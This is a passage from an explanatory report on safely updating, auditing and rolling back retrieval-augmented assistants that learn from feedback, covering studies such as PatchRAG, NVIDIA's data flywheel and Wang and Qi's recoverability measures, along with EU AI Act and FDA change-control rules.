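Here d is the average gain on n cases according to the everyday evaluator, which might be a language model. This evaluator may be too generous, so the operator compares it with a more trusted evaluation on m separate cases, where it overstates the gain by w on average. The two square roots allow for chance, and e is the permitted risk of error in each.

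For the j-th update, with R measures to test, the rule sets

e = 3α / (π² j² R)

Each update gets a smaller allowance than the one before, and the allowances add up to α however many updates there are. With α at 5%, the chance of ever accepting an update that fails the statistical requirements is at most 5%. This guarantee holds only if the test cases are independent and representative and the trusted evaluation measures the right thing.

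Testing updates this way takes a lot of data. Lonkar gives an example with three measures and an α of 5%, in which the true gain exceeds the required margin by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. To be confident of accepting this gain, the operator needs 84,564 observations per measure for the first update and 231,929 for the hundredth. A help desk with 2,000 questions a week would take about 42 weeks to collect the first set.

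Lonkar tested the rule only in simulations, without a real agent. When the everyday evaluator overstated gains by 0.25, a rule that ignored this accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series, while Lonkar's rule accepted none. In another test, the cases used to measure the overstatement were unrepresentative and put it at only 0.05. Lonkar's rule then accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 series.

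### The cost of waiting

Testing a correction delays it, and people keep getting the wrong answer in the meantime. Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measure the time from when someone provides a correction until the system is ready to use it, which they call correction lag. If 40 employees a day ask for a server address that has changed, ten working days of testing mean 400 more wrong answers.

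PatchRAG applies corrections immediately. It stores each one as a question, a corrected answer and the supporting text. For each new question, it scores every stored correction by how similar its question and supporting text are to the new question, weighting both equally. It then adds the best matches to the language model's input. Across three question sets, this raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.3. Retraining the language model with the RAFT method raised the score from 52.5 to 57.3 and took much longer to take effect. The test favoured PatchRAG because the store held a correction to a rephrased version of every test question.

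Bad corrections also take effect immediately. The team tested this by replacing some of the corrected answers with wrong ones, or by storing a right and a wrong answer to the same question:

| Corrections in the store | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None from experts | 36.2 | 76.8 | 44.8 |
| All correct | 49.2 | 81.6 | 52.5 |
| Half wrong | 44.1 | 78.0 | 42.6 |
| Three quarters wrong | 37.2 | 74.8 | 32.5 |
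| A right and a wrong answer to each | 43.9 | 78.2 | 42.4 |

When half the corrections were wrong, they still raised the system's score on Natural Questions but lowered it on HotpotQA, whose questions need evidence from two articles. Entries with no answer lowered the score on both sets, to 33.2 and 37.1 respectively. Applying corrections immediately therefore makes sense when the people who supply the answers are usually right, but much less sense when the only feedback is a thumbs-down.

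### A reviewed loop at NVIDIA

Operators can take a middle course between instant updates and a year of testing by having people look for the causes of complaints and then fixing those causes in batches. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA did this with an internal assistant for its 30,000 employees. The assistant answers about 2,000 questions a week on subjects such as IT, benefits and company policy. In three months, it received 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings.

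The team traced 8.45% of the negative ratings to two faults. Sometimes the assistant sent a question to the wrong specialised component, as when a question about vacation days in Canada went to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. At other times, it rephrased the question wrongly before searching, as when it expanded "RESS" to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services". The team retrained the parts responsible. The other 91.5% of negative ratings had other causes, so retraining these parts on every negative rating would mostly have used irrelevant examples.

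Checking the diagnosis was also worthwhile. A language model flagged 140 questions as sent to the wrong component, but only 32 had been. If the system had updated itself from those flags, more than three quarters of the corrections would have been wrong.

The retrained component that directs questions matched the old one's accuracy of 96% and cut the time per question from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds. Rephrasing accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, but this test used questions that a language model had generated from four real failures. These results don't show whether employees got better answers. Shukla and colleagues recommend releasing updates to limited groups of users first and watching accuracy, speed and feedback.

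AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, similarly recommends that operators collect feedback continuously but test changes offline and release them gradually, because noisy feedback can make an agent worse and an automatic update can reach every user at once. AWS sells tools for this kind of testing, but its advice fits the evidence from Fang and colleagues and from NVIDIA.

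### What can take effect at once

The break-even rule for downgrading a flagged record also applies to releasing an update at once. Immediate release is better on average if the chance that the update is right exceeds h/(g + h), where g is now the harm that a correct update prevents by arriving early and h is the harm that a wrong one causes. If a wrong update does 19 times as much harm as a correct one prevents by arriving early, that chance must exceed 95%.

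A technician's correction to a single fact, such as a server address, should usually take effect at once. The technician is probably right, the change affects few questions, and the operator can easily undo it. The same applies to a notice about a current outage, if it has an end date. PatchRAG's results support applying corrections from experts immediately, but not guesses based on ratings.

Changes to the retriever, the re-ranker or the search settings should wait for a held-out test and a staged release, because they can break answers that nobody complained about. Lessons that an agent wrote for itself and answers it generated should also wait, because their errors can spread to later records. An update that loosens a safeguard, such as the identity check before a password reset, needs a person's approval however well it scores, because one serious failure may barely change an average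 over hundreds of questions.

Rare questions may never come up often enough for a statistical test. If a printer error occurs three times a year, for example, a technician can try the fix on the printer instead.

The help desk can also withdraw an answer before it has a replacement. If a technician finds that an article's instructions delete users' files, the assistant should stop showing the article immediately and refer people to a technician while someone tests a new version.

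## Tracing and undoing updates, and what the law requires

An update can pass every test and still cause a wrong answer a month later. The operator then has to find that update and undo it without losing the good updates made since.

### A wrong answer last Tuesday

Suppose an employee asked the help desk assistant last Tuesday how to unlock an account from home, and it sent him to a reset page that the company had closed in the summer. An auditor who wants to know why has to work from records, because the system has changed since Tuesday and now gives the right page when she types in the same question.

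In this invented case, the records show that the language model read four items. The first was a note the assistant had saved in March, when the old page still worked. The article with the new page ranked fifth, so the model never saw it. Two updates caused this. Over several months, thumbs-up ratings had moved the note from sixth place to first, which pushed the article from fourth to fifth. Then, on the Friday before, a bandit had cut the number of items per question from eight to four to save time. If the operator had undone either update, the model would have seen the article.

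The auditor can find this out only if the operator has kept the right records:

| What to keep | What the auditor learns from it |
|---|---|
| The versions of the knowledge store, retriever, settings and language model in use on Tuesday | Whether the same question goes wrong again under the same conditions |
| The items retrieved, in order, with the text the model read | Whether the search or the model was at fault |
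| The usage signals behind each update, and the test it passed | Why the note rose and why the number of items fell |
| Links from each saved entry to the records behind it | Where the old address came from, and which other entries repeat it |

The retrieved text is often the most useful of these. If the right article had been among the four items, the search would have worked and the error would have come from the model. The text also remains useful when an exact replay is impossible because the operator rented the language model from another company that has since withdrawn it.

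In a replay, the auditor should also ask the question several times, because Fang and colleagues found that a model can give different answers from the same memory.

If a system has made 2,000 updates since it last answered correctly, an auditor can test whether the version halfway through was already wrong, then keep halving the remaining stretch. About 11 steps will find the update at which the answer changed, provided it changed only once. Finding the cause is much harder when several entries contain the same mistake. If two saved notes both give an old address, removing either one alone leaves the answer wrong, and the auditor may conclude that neither matters. With 20 suspect entries, there are over a million combinations to remove.

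### Small updates, personal stores and deleted data

Some updates are too small for a single one to explain anything. In Online-Optimized RAG, every article's embedding shifts a little after every question. For 3,000 articles with 1,500 numbers each, one full copy of the embeddings takes about 18 megabytes, so saving a copy after each of 2,000 weekly questions would take 36 gigabytes. The help desk could instead save one copy a week, along with each question's embedding, the article shown and whether it succeeded. These records add only about 12 megabytes a week, and the auditor can rebuild the embeddings as they were on Tuesday by rerunning the update rule from the weekly copy.

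But the rebuilt embeddings only show where the note ranked, not why. It may have risen because of 300 ratings, each of which moved it slightly and none of which looked like a mistake. In that case, the auditor can criticise the rule that turned ratings into rank, but can't attribute the rise to a single decision.

Giving each user a separate store protects people from one another's false notes, but it means no two people use quite the same system. If the March note sits only in the employee's store, the auditor will get the right answer from her own account, even with last Tuesday's software. So the operator needs a history of every store, and the auditor needs permission to read notes that may come from private conversations.

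An employee may also ask the company to delete his data. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between tasks, found that deletion usually changes one copy of an entry, while summaries and embeddings made from it survive. Some systems only lower an entry's weight over time, so some questions can still retrieve it.

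Thorough deletion makes the auditor's job harder because the weekly replay needs every question in order. Once the operator removes one employee's questions, the result no longer matches the system that ran on Tuesday. The operator could compromise by keeping a marker with the entry's number, dates and links but none of its text. The auditor could then see that the answer depended on a deleted entry, but not what the entry contained. In a small office, even the marker may reveal whose case it was.

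Ding and colleagues argue that audits mostly fail because, much earlier, the system saved an entry without recording its provenance, meaning where the entry came from and which other items went into it. Nobody can reliably add this later. Of the works they surveyed, 269 dealt with retrieval and 88 with audit. Their companion survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of these systems, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

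### Signals that engineers can repair

Once the auditor has found the fault, fixing it is easier in some kinds of retriever than in others. Hyung-Jin Kim, a search engineer who spent many years on Navboost, Google's click signal, discussed the company's approach with James Allan, an expert in the US antitrust case. According to notes of their call, an exhibit titled *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (US Department of Justice, 2025), almost every ranking signal at Google is "hand-crafted", except RankBrain and DeepRank, which rely on language models.

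Hand-crafted signals still use data. For most of them, engineers take page content, clicks and ratings from human assessors and fit a curve to them. Often this is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns a raw measurement into a score, and the engineers work out where its threshold should lie. A help desk could score how up to date its articles are in the same way:

score = 1 / (1 + exp((age − 24) / 6))

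where age is in months. A one-year-old article scores 0.88, a two-year-old one 0.5 and a three-year-old one 0.12. If the auditor finds that a correct three-year-old article about a rare printer error keeps sinking, an engineer can change the 24 to 48, and the article's score rises to 0.88. The engineer should still test the change on other questions, since every old article rises with it.

A learned re-ranker might also have learned to rank old articles lower, but that tendency would be spread over millions of weights. The team would have to retrain it on examples of old articles that are still correct, then check what else the retraining had changed. Kim said Google prefers hand-crafted signals because it knows what to fix when one breaks. He said that Microsoft's more heavily learned systems are harder to repair and that deep learning has made this worse.

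The drawback is that engineers can only build a signal for something they have thought to measure. A learned embedding can match "can't connect from home" with "VPN login errors", but a curve based on an article's age or clicks could not. Google therefore uses both kinds of signal, and the notes describe a system called eDeepRank, which is meant to break signals from language models into more transparent components. Kim didn't know much about how it works.

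The notes contain no measurements of how long repairs take. Google's lawyers were on this call too, and much of it concerned how easily competitors could copy the curves if Google had to share its click data. Kim's comparison with Microsoft therefore deserves some scepticism. His basic point doesn't depend on the comparison, because a person can inspect and change a threshold but not a million weights.

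### Following a lesson back to its source

Notes that an agent writes for itself are readable, so the main difficulty is knowing what they are based on. Lee and colleagues' WikiTrace, which did better with linked lessons than with the same lessons alone, stores each lesson in three layers. The top layer gives a short instruction, when it applies, and whether the original attempt succeeded. The second summarizes why the attempt went well or badly, and the third contains the complete, unedited record. WikiTrace never changes or deletes a lesson, so it can contain contradictory lessons.

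The agent sees all the lessons before a task. It is instructed to open the record behind a lesson if the lesson seems doubtful or incomplete, or if an action fails. In one Minecraft crafting task, a lesson from a failed attempt ruled out a method that another lesson recommended. The agent checked the record of the successful attempt, saw that the method had worked, and used it. An agent with the same lessons but no records followed the wrong lesson and failed.

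In three benchmarks set in simulated worlds, the agent opened a record in 22% of its runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. It changed its plan because of what it read in 43% of the runs where it opened one. The runs where the plan changed scored 8.3 points higher than the version without links, compared with 4.4 points higher for runs where the record only confirmed the plan or went unused.

The links may not explain all of the improvement. Runs in which the agent opened nothing still scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than the version without links, and in those runs the agent reported relying on fewer lessons. The version without links also lacked the instructions about when to doubt a lesson, and those instructions may have made the agent more selective. The version with links costs an operator only 1.17 times as much per task as using the lessons alone.

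Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a link to the source "does not verify the insight". For example, the help desk's March note could link to a real call in which the old page unlocked an account. The record would fully support the note, because the note was true in March. The middle layer can also mislead, because the language model that explained why an attempt failed was told only that it had failed. WikiTrace also shows the agent every lesson at once. A help desk with thousands of notes couldn't do that, so it would have to search for the relevant lessons and could miss the one that mattered.

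### Why restoring a file is not full rollback

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. The simplest way to do this at the help desk is to replace the current knowledge store with a copy made before the fault. This also removes every good correction made after that copy, and it restores any data that employees have since asked the company to delete. The operator has to repeat those deletions, and ideally reapplies the good corrections too.

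The restored store may not stay correct if the assistant's memory still holds cases in which it followed the old note, because the assistant can write the same note again from those cases. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction. Embeddings and re-rankers trained while the note was in use may also need to be restored to versions from the same date as the store.

Restoring the store does not undo effects outside the system. If 60 employees were sent to the closed page, they still have the wrong address, and some may have passed it on. The operator can search the log of retrieved items for every answer that used the note and write to the people who received one. Some effects last even when people know about the change. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, for example, X users kept following the new accounts.

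Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, about 6%, had any rollback mechanism. That count combines three different operations:

- Undoing a change to the system's own state, such as restoring an earlier version of a note.
- Undoing a task that is partly complete. If the assistant has ordered a replacement laptop and closed the old one's account, it has to cancel the order and reopen the account.
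- Undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment or a password reset for someone who wasn't the account's owner.

Ding and colleagues consider 27 a conservative count for the first operation but almost certainly too high for the third. Their survey covers published research, and they don't claim it is complete, so it can't be used to estimate how many commercial products have good backups. It does suggest that researchers have given far more attention to adding memories than to undoing those additions. Ding and colleagues also explain that rollback is hard to add later because an agent has to record, when it acts, which entry prompted the action and how to reverse it. In the laptop example, the agent has to save the order number because nobody can cancel the order without it.

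### Measuring an undo

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, propose ways to measure how recoverable an update is. Both work at Uniphore, which has a platform on which agents improve themselves. Their first measure, re-approval, is 0 if the operator kept the old version, because undoing the update then only means restoring that version. It is 1 if the old version is gone, because a person or model then has to write a replacement that passes the same check that approved the bad update.

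Restoration fidelity is the share of test tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as before the update. Blast radius is the share of test tasks whose outcome changed while the update was in use. Since an agent's results vary from run to run, Wang and Qi also ran an unchanged agent twice to see how much these figures change by chance.

They tested this on simulated airline customer service, using changes to an agent's written instructions. In one case they restored a saved copy of the original instructions. In another they hid the original and had a language model write three replacements.

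| | Same outcome as before the update | Same outcome when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copy | 95% | 95% |
| First replacement | 75% | 98% |
| Second replacement | 83% | 98% |
| Third replacement | 90% | 98% |

The saved copy restored the original behaviour, as expected from identical instructions, but none of the replacements did. The last column varies because the two tests used different sets of tasks. The three replacements were close rewrites of one another, and the platform's check rejected all of them, so the figures show what would have happened if it had let them through. Even with these limits, an assistant that shortens its notes should keep each earlier version, because a model can't be relied on to rewrite what it has lost.

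To measure blast radius, Wang and Qi ran three approved updates on 50 tasks each. The updates changed the outcome of 24%, 28% and 24% of the tasks, compared with 8% for an unchanged agent. The average change was 17 percentage points above chance (95% confidence interval 8 to 27). Because 18 outcomes went from failure to success and 20 from success to failure, an operator who watched only the average success rate would have seen almost no change.

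If a help-desk update had the same reach, it would change the outcome for about 340 of 2,000 questions a week. In a staged release to 5% of questions, it would change the outcome for about 17 a week. Undoing the update would prevent further changes but wouldn't take back the answers already given.

Wang and Qi use these ideas in a rule that lets an update take effect without a person's approval only if the operator has kept the old version and measured how well the automatic check agrees with a trusted one. They score agreement from −1 to 1, and a check that approves everything scores 0. On the airline tasks, a language model acting as judge scored 0.70, although with so few tasks the true figure could be as low as 0.36. Updates chosen using weaker checks were slightly worse in their tests, but this could have been due to chance, so the research doesn't establish how high the score needs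 to be.

An approval in an audit log needs evidence that the check behind it works, as a test on Uniphore's own platform shows. A language model scored how varied a set of training examples was, and was supposed to lower the score if a few tasks supplied most of the examples. In the setting the company used, the model gave a score of 0.25 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the examples were. It gave the same score when the researchers removed all information about the imbalance. An auditor reading the log would have seen a plausible number each time. Wang and Qi recommend repeating this removal test whenever the model, its instructions or the format of the request changes.

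The evidence comes from one company's platform and one kind of update. Changes to a retriever or a knowledge store could have wider or narrower effects, which an operator would have to measure.

### What the EU requires of systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act has rules on feedback loops and records, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review's summary, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The help desk falls outside these categories, so a better example is a search tool that ranks job applicants' CVs and learns from which ones recruiters open.

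Recruiters mostly open the CVs at the top of the list. If the ranking tool is trained to treat those clicks as signs of quality, it will rank similar applicants higher next time. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's online text of *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must remove, or minimise as far as they can, the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such loops. The paragraph doesn't specify which measures, or how to judge whether they are enough. Correcting for position and occasionally showing lower-ranked applicants would be reasonable options.

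*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article lists detailed minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a database. These include the database searched and the input that led to a match, which is close to what the help desk's auditor needed. For a CV search, the article mentions neither the items retrieved nor the signals behind an update.

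The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the EU AI Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from how they divide tasks and check each other.

How long logs are kept also matters when errors build up slowly. According to *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months. If the help desk kept its logs for only six months, the log of the March call behind the faulty note would be gone by October.

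None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Articles 12 and 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I.

Systems already in use before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The provision doesn't specify whether thousands of small learned updates can add up to a significant design change. The answer could determine whether the rules apply to a CV search system that keeps adjusting its ranking but never gets a new version.

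### Changes planned in advance

Regulators usually assess a product once, before sale, which doesn't suit a system that keeps changing. The EU and the US have taken similar approaches, in which the developer describes the expected changes in advance and changes within that description don't need a new assessment.

In the EU, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Under paragraph 4 of *Article 43*, a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as substantial if the provider settled it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The provider of the CV search could state, for example, that the ranking will adjust each month to recruiters' choices, within set limits and after a fixed test. That plan wouldn't cover a later decision to learn from applicants' social media posts.

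The 2026 regulation rewrote another paragraph of Article 43 but left this exception unchanged. It also didn't postpone the article, which applies from 2 August 2026, the general start date in *Article 113*. In practice the exception has little effect until late 2027, when the requirements that an assessment checks begin to apply.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls such a description a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers device software that uses AI. As Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical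 Devices*, once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each. Other changes can still require an application.

Suppose a medical device includes a search tool that finds treatment guidelines for doctors. The manufacturer's plan might allow the ranking to change every month within a fixed set of approved guidelines. The manufacturer would test each new ranking on held-out questions and restore the old one if the new one missed an essential guideline. The impact assessment would consider what happens when a doctor doesn't see a warning.

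The FDA reviews the plan before authorising the device. In the EU, providers of most Annex III systems, including those used in employment, carry out the assessment themselves, so no outside body has to agree that the limits are sensible.

Advance plans suit changes to a ranking better than lessons that an agent writes for itself. A developer can describe how a ranking of known documents may change, and test whether it stayed within those limits. But nobody knows what a lesson will contain until the agent has written it. The plan could limit the subjects of the lessons and set tests they must pass, but it couldn't list the changes in advance.

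### Retrieval systems outside both sets of rules

Most of the systems discussed so far fall outside both the EU's high-risk rules and the FDA's plans. These include ordinary company help desks and, in their usual uses, web search engines, shopping recommendations, coding assistants and personal agents with a memory. Developers can let these systems learn from clicks or from the systems' own notes without a plan for future changes, and neither set of rules requires the developers to keep the records an auditor would need.

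The European Union's 2026 regulation also narrowed what counts as a safety component, which is one of the grounds for classifying AI as high-risk. AI that a product uses only for user assistance, convenience or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A search box in a machine's digital manual would therefore usually not be a safety component, but a tool that retrieves the emergency shutdown procedure might be.

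The same regulation makes the EU's AI Office responsible for supervising AI built into very large search engines and online platforms. This determines who enforces the Act against their providers, but doesn't make web search high-risk. Other rules can still apply to all these systems, including data protection law and the AI Act's rules on marking generated text.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on how it is used, so it can move into that category without any change to its software. If the company began searching the help desk's saved cases for evidence about whom to promote, it would be using the system for employment decisions.
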